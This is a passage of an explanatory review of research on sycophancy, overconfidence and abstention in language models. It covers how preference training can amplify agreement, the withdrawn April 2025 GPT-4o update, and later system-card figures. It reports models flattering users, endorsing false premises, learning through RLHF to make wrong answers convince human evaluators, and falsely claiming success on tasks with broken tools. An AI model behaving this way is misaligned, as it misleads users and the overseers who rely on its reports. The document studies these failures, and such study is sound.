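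Fewer than half of the responses have been audited. Correcting their labels hardly changed the TriviaQA result, where the selector's lead over the P(True) filter fell from 1.83 to 1.80 points per 100 questions. On NQ-Open, the correction raised the selector's score from −1.20 to −0.40, with an interval from −1.52 to 0.64. The original finding that the selector did worse than always abstaining is therefore uncertain, but there is no sign that it did better.

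Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 91% of the 300 responses they checked. It rejected 25 correct answers and wrongly accepted only one response, so a lenient judge is unlikely to explain TAPS's low risk.

### Filters on unfamiliar questions

The researchers trained and calibrated the selector on TriviaQA alone, then tested whether it transferred to NQ-Open, a version of NaturalQuestions without documents. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its probabilities were too high. At a threshold of 0.65, only 54% of the answers it released were right. Labelled examples from the new dataset might correct the probabilities, but developers often cannot get such examples for the questions users will ask.

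Probes also do poorly on new kinds of data, perhaps even more so. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that every detector it tested did no better than chance on such data. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained a standard probe and an improved one on two question sets and tested them on a third, and neither transferred reliably. *ICR Probe* (2025) reported more encouraging results. Its probe, which tracks how activations change from layer to layer, had an AUROC of at least 0.66 on unseen datasets. That is better than chance but well below what Terven and colleagues' selector achieved on NQ-Open.

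Zhang and colleagues tested TAPS only on questions from the same dataset they had used to train each model and fit each probe. TruthRL improved scores on three question sets that were not used in its training. The 1.5-point advantage of TAPS therefore applies to developers who have labelled questions like those their users will ask. Semantic entropy does not require labels, but TAPS and TruthRL were practically tied when it was used.

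### Abstentions that need more than a filter

Both comparisons used short factual questions with known answers and models of at most 14 billion parameters. On harder reasoning problems, a developer can improve a model's answers without further training by letting it reason for longer. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme) combined longer reasoning with a confidence threshold and found that the extra computation produced more correct answers. A filter suits this approach because it can score whatever final answer the model gives.

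A filter is less suitable when the question is faulty. If a user asks how long a journey takes but gives no distance, "I don't know" is less useful than pointing out that the distance is missing. In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang reward a model both for abstaining on such questions and for identifying the missing information. A confidence threshold could block a made-up journey time, but it couldn't tell the user what is missing.

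A long answer, such as a biography, may contain twenty correct statements and two false ones, and withholding all of it wastes the correct ones. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* fine-tunes models on responses in which the parts the model gets wrong have been removed or replaced with "Unsure from Here". A threshold chosen before fine-tuning determines how much remains. When tuned for the highest correctness, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model went from 51% to 87% correct, but its answers became less complete. Neither October study tested a filter that works on parts of an answer, so their findings in favor of filtering may not apply to long answers.

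## Fixed reward models learned from human preferences

Nearly all the training described so far needs questions with known answers. Most requests to a chatbot, such as a request for comments on a poem, have no known answer. Developers therefore usually train the policy against a fixed reward model fitted to human comparisons of replies, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with the user or sound confident, the reward model can learn that preference and the policy can exaggerate it.

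### How comparisons become a reward

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, gives each response a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one response to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean that raters are evenly split. A score 1 point higher for A means that 73% of raters prefer A, and a score 2 points higher means that 88% do.

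The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score r. For each comparison, training lowers the loss −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

A reward model can predict raters' preferences perfectly and still give a false answer a higher reward than a true one. Suppose a user asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Response A offers an explanation, and response B says that the wall is not visible from there. If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward model fits their preferences best by scoring A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

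The policy next trains for high reward, with an anchor that penalises drifting from the starting model. If this training reached its exact optimum, the probability of each response y would be

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)}$$

where k measures optimisation pressure: it is larger when the anchor is weaker. If the starting model gives response A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time, training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 to the power k. The policy gives the false answer 39% of the time at k = 1, 76% at k = 5 and 96% at k = 10, although only 60% of raters preferred it.

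### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that real raters lean this way. The researchers had GPT-4 label how the two responses differed on 23 features in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses. When the researchers optimised responses against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

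Unlike this analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated agreeing with a mistaken user from agreeing with one who is right. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated how far each response agreed with it on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its yes-or-no judgments of whether a response agreed inappropriately matched human labels on about 92% of nearly 400 test items. In the table, the gap is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

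| Dataset | Preferred the more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred the less agreeable | Gap | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the Great Wall example, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF comes from cases where agreeing is appropriate, but in Chatbot Arena the preference is strongest for moral and interpersonal claims that are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters generally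 want flattery. They also warn that a reward model trained on a dataset full of valid claims might still learn that agreement is good in general. They did not train any models on these comparisons, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### When optimisation amplifies agreement

A real policy can write many different answers to the Great Wall question. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens in this general case. For a prompt with a false premise, let p_agree and p_correct be the shares of the starting model's answers that accept the premise and that correct it. Let m_agree and m_correct be the averages of e^{kr} within each group, and Z its average over all answers. At the exact optimum, the share of agreeing answers changes by

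$$\frac{p_{\text{agree}}\;p_{\text{correct}}\,(m_{\text{agree}}-m_{\text{correct}})}{Z}$$

Agreement therefore rises exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct. The product in front is 0.25 when the starting model agrees half the time and about 0.01 when it agrees once in a hundred answers, so training has little agreement to amplify in a model that already corrects its users reliably.

Under weak optimisation, comparing m_agree with m_correct amounts to comparing average rewards. Under strong optimisation, rare answers with very high rewards can determine which is larger. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 3, while every correction has a reward of 1. Corrections then have the higher average reward, at 1 compared with 0.3. At k = 0.5, m_agree is 1.35 and m_correct is 1.65, so agreement falls. At k = 2, they are 41.2 and 7.4, so agreement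 rises, a reversal that a developer who checked only average rewards would miss.

The reward model learns the raters' bias from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. For each pair, Shapira and colleagues convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, then average over pairs, weighted by how often the starting model writes each answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and there is unlimited data, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when this weighted average is positive.

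Correction can get a higher average reward than agreement even when most raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, with one agreeing answer and five equally common corrections, 60% of raters might prefer the agreeing answer to each of four corrections, which gives log-odds of +0.41. Only 5% might prefer it to the fifth, an unusually good correction, which gives −2.94. The average is −0.26, which favors correction.

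Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers endorsing the mistake received the higher average reward.

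They then had a fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. The test's design partly guarantees this result, since the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The test is still somewhat informative, because the answers used for sorting came from a different model.

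It is still unclear why raters would favour agreement. Some may prefer a supportive reply even when they know the user is wrong, while others may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes make the bias strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Chatbot Arena works this way, and its large gap on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. However, the three datasets in the Meta study differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test it.

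### A penalty for agreement

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false premise:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

In the Great Wall example, the penalty is 0.41 at any k, which cancels the raters' bias and returns the policy to agreeing 30% of the time. In the example with one highly rewarded agreeing answer, the penalty is 0.86 at k = 2 and zero at k = 0.5, where agreement was already falling without it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to the policy from ordinary RLHF. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what the policy learns from the reward model about other qualities.

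They did not train a model with it. The nearest evidence they cite comes from Papadatos and Freedman, who showed in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic. A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so a developer would use one λ for all prompts with false premises.

Recognising agreement and false premises automatically is the harder problem, because users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral reply can look like mild endorsement. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, which would again be reward hacking.

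### Sycophancy before preference training

The penalty can stop training from adding sycophancy, but it doesn't remove what the starting model already had, which may be most of it. Researchers commonly attribute sycophancy to preference training, and OpenAI gave a similar account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by measuring sycophancy after each training stage of three small open models whose developers had published the intermediate versions.

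They used three benchmarks. SycEval challenges the model's answers to mathematical and medical questions with up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the score here counts cases where the model abandons a correct answer. The Perez benchmark measures how often the model sides with an opinion the user has expressed. ELEPHANT measures excessive validation and similar behaviour in personal advice. All scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

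| Benchmark | Model | Pre-trained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
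| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy in these models.

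The 92% figure understates how much the later training stages add to sycophancy, at least on the Perez benchmark, where a model that sided with the user at random would score 50. Counting only points above 50, Tülu 3 after fine-tuning had 83% of the sycophancy it had after preference training, and OLMo 3 after fine-tuning had 68% of the sycophancy of its final version. Most of OLMo 3's increase came after preference training, in a last stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, though the study does not establish why.

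Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to find a direction that represents sycophancy, then measured how strongly training examples aligned with it. On average, fine-tuning data and preference data scored about the same in SmolLM3, while fine-tuning data scored somewhat higher in Tülu 3 and lower in OLMo 3. Since the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, the researchers infer that fine-tuning exposed the models to the most sycophancy.

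Counting examples this way may understate the influence of preference data, because preference training works on the difference between two responses. In all three families, the chosen responses pointed further in the sycophantic direction than the rejected ones. Human preferences may also have had an earlier influence through the fine-tuning data, because much of it came from other language models that had already been through preference training.

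### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in one of the same models, OLMo 3. They challenged its correct answers to multiple-choice questions with remarks such as "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training.

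OLMo 3's preference stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. DPO makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, and the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training serves as its reward. In about half of OLMo 3's pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one.

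When challenged, the larger Qwen model gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. OLMo 3 gave way 35% of the time after training only on pairs that marked the larger model's response as preferred. When the researchers swapped the labels, the figure fell to 0.6%. They repeated the experiment with other pairs of teacher models, 15 in all, and found that the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate.

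The preference pairs show little obvious sycophancy. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples had a user correcting a fact, and in none of those did the model wrongly give in. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not reduce sycophancy, so the signal seems to be weak in any one example but present across the dataset. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase in sycophancy, so the effect also depends on the contrast between responses. Six other training methods that use contrasts had at least as large an effect as DPO.

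This complicates the account of how comparisons introduce bias. Shapira and colleagues derive the reward for a prompt from comparisons on that same prompt. By that reasoning, OLMo 3's data should have discouraged agreement with false premises. But the data contained almost no cases of a user challenging a correct answer, so the policy's behaviour in those cases depends on what it generalises from other prompts, which the theory does not cover. The resulting reward can still meet the condition for amplification. Models wrote the responses and no person compared them, so a preference stage can increase sycophancy without raters who enjoy being agreed with.

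### How far the studies conflict

Shapira and colleagues' theory conflicts with *Don't Blame The Preferences* less than the titles suggest. The theory gives a condition under which optimisation increases sycophancy, and their measurements imply that sycophancy should fall on many prompts. This is compatible with a small average change, up in some models and down in others. The theory also assumes that the starting model already gives some sycophantic answers. Yang and colleagues measure sycophancy at each training stage, so they can show by which stage most of it was already present in three model families, but not what a biased reward would do to another model. Two of their models used DPO and SmolLM3 used a related method, so none was trained against a separate fixed reward model, although DPO aims at the same optimum.

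Two studies disagree about how much preference training affected OLMo 3. Its rate of abandoning correct answers rose from 60.5% to 63.8% when Yang and colleagues tested it on SycEval, but from 12% to 32% in the experiment by Blank and colleagues. The two tests differ in difficulty. SycEval applies up to four rebuttals, which may make most models give in even before preference training, leaving little room for an increase. Blank and colleagues use a single challenge and only questions that every model they tested first answered correctly. Both groups found that Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers less often after its preference stage, although Yang and colleagues also found that it sided with users' opinions more often. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's preference data with pairs from the two Qwen models, it abandoned correct answers more than twice as often as before preference training.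 The choice of preference data therefore seems to affect this behaviour more than whether there is a preference stage at all.

### Automated judges and user profiles

Developers can replace human raters with a judge that follows a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that sound desirable but were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one rubric that emphasised it and another that suppressed it. The request did not mention sycophancy, yet the rubric that emphasised social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

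They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO under each rubric for 1,000 steps. Models trained with values emphasised agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained with values suppressed and 37.9% under a neutral rubric. Emphasis led to more sycophancy than suppression for all 20 values, and the gap grew throughout training. However, the gap was only three percentage points, even though the values had been chosen to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasis sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

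Giving a model information about the user had a larger effect, without any training. In tests of 14 models, a one-paragraph profile of the user placed directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Every model became more agreeable, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The user's profile added only 3.9 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated it from the question. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so these figures do not show how often deployed assistants behave this way.

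### Reward models that favour stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models can also favour confidence. They took responses from a standard test set for reward models and made two copies of each, identical except that one ended with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and the other with a low one (0 to 3). The reward models preferred the high-confidence copy, even when raters had rejected the response. This bias could explain why models mostly state high confidence after preference training.

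Their first repair, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Its name comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO descends. For every comparison, the researchers attach high and low confidence to both responses and minimise

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen, high}}-r_{\text{chosen, low}}\big)-\ln\sigma\big(r_{\text{rejected, low}}-r_{\text{rejected, high}}\big)$$

The reward model thus learns to prefer high confidence on responses that raters chose and low confidence on responses they rejected.

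The other repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare response as r̂, and compares that score with a running average r̄ of recent scores. With stated confidence s between 0 and 1, the policy receives

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1.0. A response that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 if it states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. A response that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% and 0.9 at 10%.

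The table shows the ECE of Llama3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. "PPO, asked for confidence" uses the ordinary reward model, but a quarter of its single-turn training prompts include a request for confidence, as in PPO-M. All the datasets except GSM8K are multiple-choice.

| Method | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Professional knowledge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
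| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| PPO | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| PPO, asked for confidence | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| PPO-M | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| PPO-C | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Ordinary PPO lowered this model's ECE on four of the five sets shown, although Leng and colleagues write that it makes calibration worse. A plausible reason is that the training prompts did not include a request for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores could not affect the training. When the prompts did include one, the ECE rose above the fine-tuned model's on all five sets. Replacing only the reward model, as PPO-M does, then lowered it. That comparison is the best evidence that the reward model's bias causes overconfidence.

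Both repairs kept the model's scores on general conversation close to those of ordinary PPO. But they mostly lowered confidence without making it better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC was 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.58 with PPO-C, compared with 0.59 before PPO. PPO-C's formula is not a proper scoring rule, because its adjustment is linear in the stated confidence. The best policy is therefore to state 100% on any response the model expects to score above average and 0% on any it expects to score below. Both repairs also treat responses that raters or the reward model liked as if they were correct, which reintroduces any preference those judges have for agreement.

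RLCR and the other confidence rewards of 2025 and 2026 avoid this last problem by checking the model's answers against known correct answers. They cannot train confidence on requests that have no known answer, but PPO-M and PPO-C can still be used for those requests.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Optimising for approval may also teach a model to make its errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to check each answer about a story and could read the story. After the question-answering model was trained against a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points, although the model was barely more accurate. They accepted 70.2% of its wrong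 answers, up from 46.7% before training. With a reward model built for this task, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

Researchers who later examined the code objected that bugs had made the set-up unrealistic. During training, the model received only the first 482 tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000, so it usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story and could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. When the critics reran the Chatbot Arena version with full stories and a newer model that reasoned before each answer, accuracy rose along with the reward. When they repeated this run with truncated stories, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell during training, so the missing text alone cannot explain the original result.

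Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long inputs is common practice and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters with too little time to check. The critics accept that, in principle, training for approval can reward misleading answers. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody has yet measured how convincing people find the corrected model's wrong answers.

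## The withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 and later deployed models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, more sycophantic. Unlike a laboratory experiment, which can vary one cause of sycophancy at a time, the update combined several changes to the model's training. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of the failure. When training GPT-5, its next major model, the company used a measure of sycophancy as a reward signal to discourage the behavior.

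### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation) to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

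OpenAI published its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It wrote that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

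### How the rewards changed

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. They cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Among other changes, it also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of its users.

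Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters' bias towards agreement is strongest when the rater also wrote the prompt, as is usually the case with thumbs-up feedback. OpenAI concedes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. It says the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this could happen even if each change looked harmless. Suppose the primary signal gives 1.0 to an honest but unwelcome reply and 0.6 to a flattering one. Two new signals, both based on users' reactions, give 0.2 to the honest reply and 0.9 to the flattering one. If the developer adds one of them with 20% of the total weight, the honest reply still scores higher, 0.84 to 0.66. If the developer adds both at 20% each, leaving the primary signal with 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI often tests adjustments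 separately before combining them, so such an effect would show up only in tests of the combined model.

### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI tested the combined model with automated evaluations, safety tests and hands-on trials by its own experts. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and measuring their reactions. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this research part of the launch process, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

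The A/B test was also badly suited to detecting sycophancy. Its measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to flatter people for a thumbs-up should do well on these measures, so the good result was weak evidence that the new reward was safe.

Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testers were told to focus on tone and style and were given no instructions about sycophancy. OpenAI's own wording is less definite about this. The company gave more weight to favourable numbers than to a few people's impressions, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block releases over problems such as hallucination,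 deception and personality, even when A/B results look good.

### What the incident shows about causes

Sycophancy increased with the update, and OpenAI describes the restored version as more balanced. This is good evidence that something in the update caused the increase, but it does not show which change was responsible. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave a more cautious "early assessment" that each of the changes may have played a part. The evidence supports this later account better.

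The three changes could be combined in eight ways, but users saw only the versions with none or all of them. OpenAI had tested the candidate changes individually, but not for sycophancy, so those results can't rule out any of the changes as a cause. To separate the causes, a developer would need to train several versions, leaving out one change at a time, and measure sycophancy in each. OpenAI reports no such comparison in either account and gives no sycophancy score for the withdrawn model. It also leaves out the weights of the reward signals, the amount of feedback data and the training examples. Without these and the model itself, nobody outside the company can repeat the training.

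Evidence from open models suggests that the thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause. In the models that Yang and colleagues tested, excessive validation, which is close to what ChatGPT's users complained about, rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Every major GPT-4o update involved new post-training, which at OpenAI includes supervised fine-tuning, so the fresher data might have contributed if some of it was used in that stage. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI saw it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect, though a short user profile made every model in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests more agreeable.

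Shapira and colleagues say public accounts of such incidents are consistent with their theory of how preference training amplifies sycophancy. That is fair, but the GPT-4o incident is also consistent with explanations based on fine-tuning data or memory, so it provides little evidence for one explanation over the others.

### Sycophancy as a training signal in GPT-5

OpenAI decided that changing the system prompt was not enough for GPT-5, because a system prompt affects a model's output less than further training does. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025), the company took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. Shapira and colleagues later proposed a similar penalty for agreement, but OpenAI's score can also cover requests with no right answer.

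OpenAI then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled ChatGPT traffic and could provoke a bad response.

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main, which answers quickly | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking, which reasons first | 0.040 |

The GPT-4o in this table is the most recent version at the time, not the withdrawn update. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The score on the fixed messages fell by a similar 64%, which suggests that the improvement was not limited to those messages.

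Both results still depend on how OpenAI recognises sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't identify the grader in its description or say whether training and testing used the same one. If they did, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery this grader detects, which would improve both results. The published scores also measure only excessive agreement, so a model that disagreed with users too readily, including when they were right, could score very well. For real traffic, OpenAI gives only the percentage fall in sycophancy, so readers can't tell whether it fell from 10% of responses to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%.

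OpenAI soon had to decide how much warmth was acceptable. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes an announcement that GPT-5 would become friendlier because users had found it too formal. The announcement promised small touches such as "Good question", which it described as "not flattery". It also said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but gave no figures. A user in the thread complained that "Great question!" now appeared in responses where it hadn't before. This is one person's experience, but it shows that the result of such a test depends on where the grader draws the line between friendliness and flattery.

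### GPT-5's errors and abstentions

OpenAI also published SimpleQA results for models without web access. The first two columns of figures come from the system card, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| o3, its predecessor | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
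| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% |

OpenAI illustrated its argument about guessing with a high abstention rate that is specific to the small GPT-5 models. The full-sized gpt-5-thinking abstained on only 5% of questions and got 40% wrong. Under Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 3 points per error, it scores 55 − 120 = −65 per hundred questions, worse than the −56 of gpt-5-thinking-mini, which gave less than half as many right answers. With a penalty of 1 point, gpt-5-thinking scores 15 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

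GPT-5 improved much more on long answers. On prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing available, the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. In the same comparisons, responses with at least one major error were 78% less common for gpt-5-thinking and 44% less common for gpt-5-main. On public benchmarks that ask for detailed answers or biographies, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing.

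One possible reason for the difference is that a model can leave a doubtful claim out of a long answer and still be useful, whereas a SimpleQA answer is a single fact. The grading is also somewhat uncertain, since human reviewers agreed with the automated grader on only 75% of claims for the ChatGPT prompts. However, OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch errors the reviewers had missed.

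### Rewarding admissions of failure

The card also describes a reward similar to the one for saying "I don't know". OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove. For others, OpenAI disabled a tool or removed something the request depended on, such as an image.

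| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses on coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Failures to abstain on AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% |

Failures fell by between 64% and 90% on the coding, browsing and missing-image tests, which closely resemble the training tasks, but by only 16% on AbstentionBench, which outside researchers built. Training a model to admit failure in specific situations therefore seems to carry over only partly to other questions it should decline. The AbstentionBench figure also covers only questions on which the model should abstain, so it does not show whether gpt-5-thinking also declined more answerable questions.

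### Published figures for 2026 models

OpenAI ran different tests on GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. To measure factual errors, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and was less likely to repeat the flagged mistake. OpenAI charts the results but gives no rates in the text. It warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because it chose cases prone to hallucination. The selection could also favour new models. If some of the flagged mistakes were Sol's own, the test would include questions Sol had already failed, and even an equally accurate new model would look better.

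Another test gives the model a task that normally requires a web search, makes the search tool unavailable and checks whether the model admits this in its final message. In an updated version from late September, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra failed to admit it in 1.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 77.8%. Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's in the original version and almost 50 times in the updated one, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products. These figures can't be compared with GPT-5's 11% for broken browsing tools, because the tasks are different.

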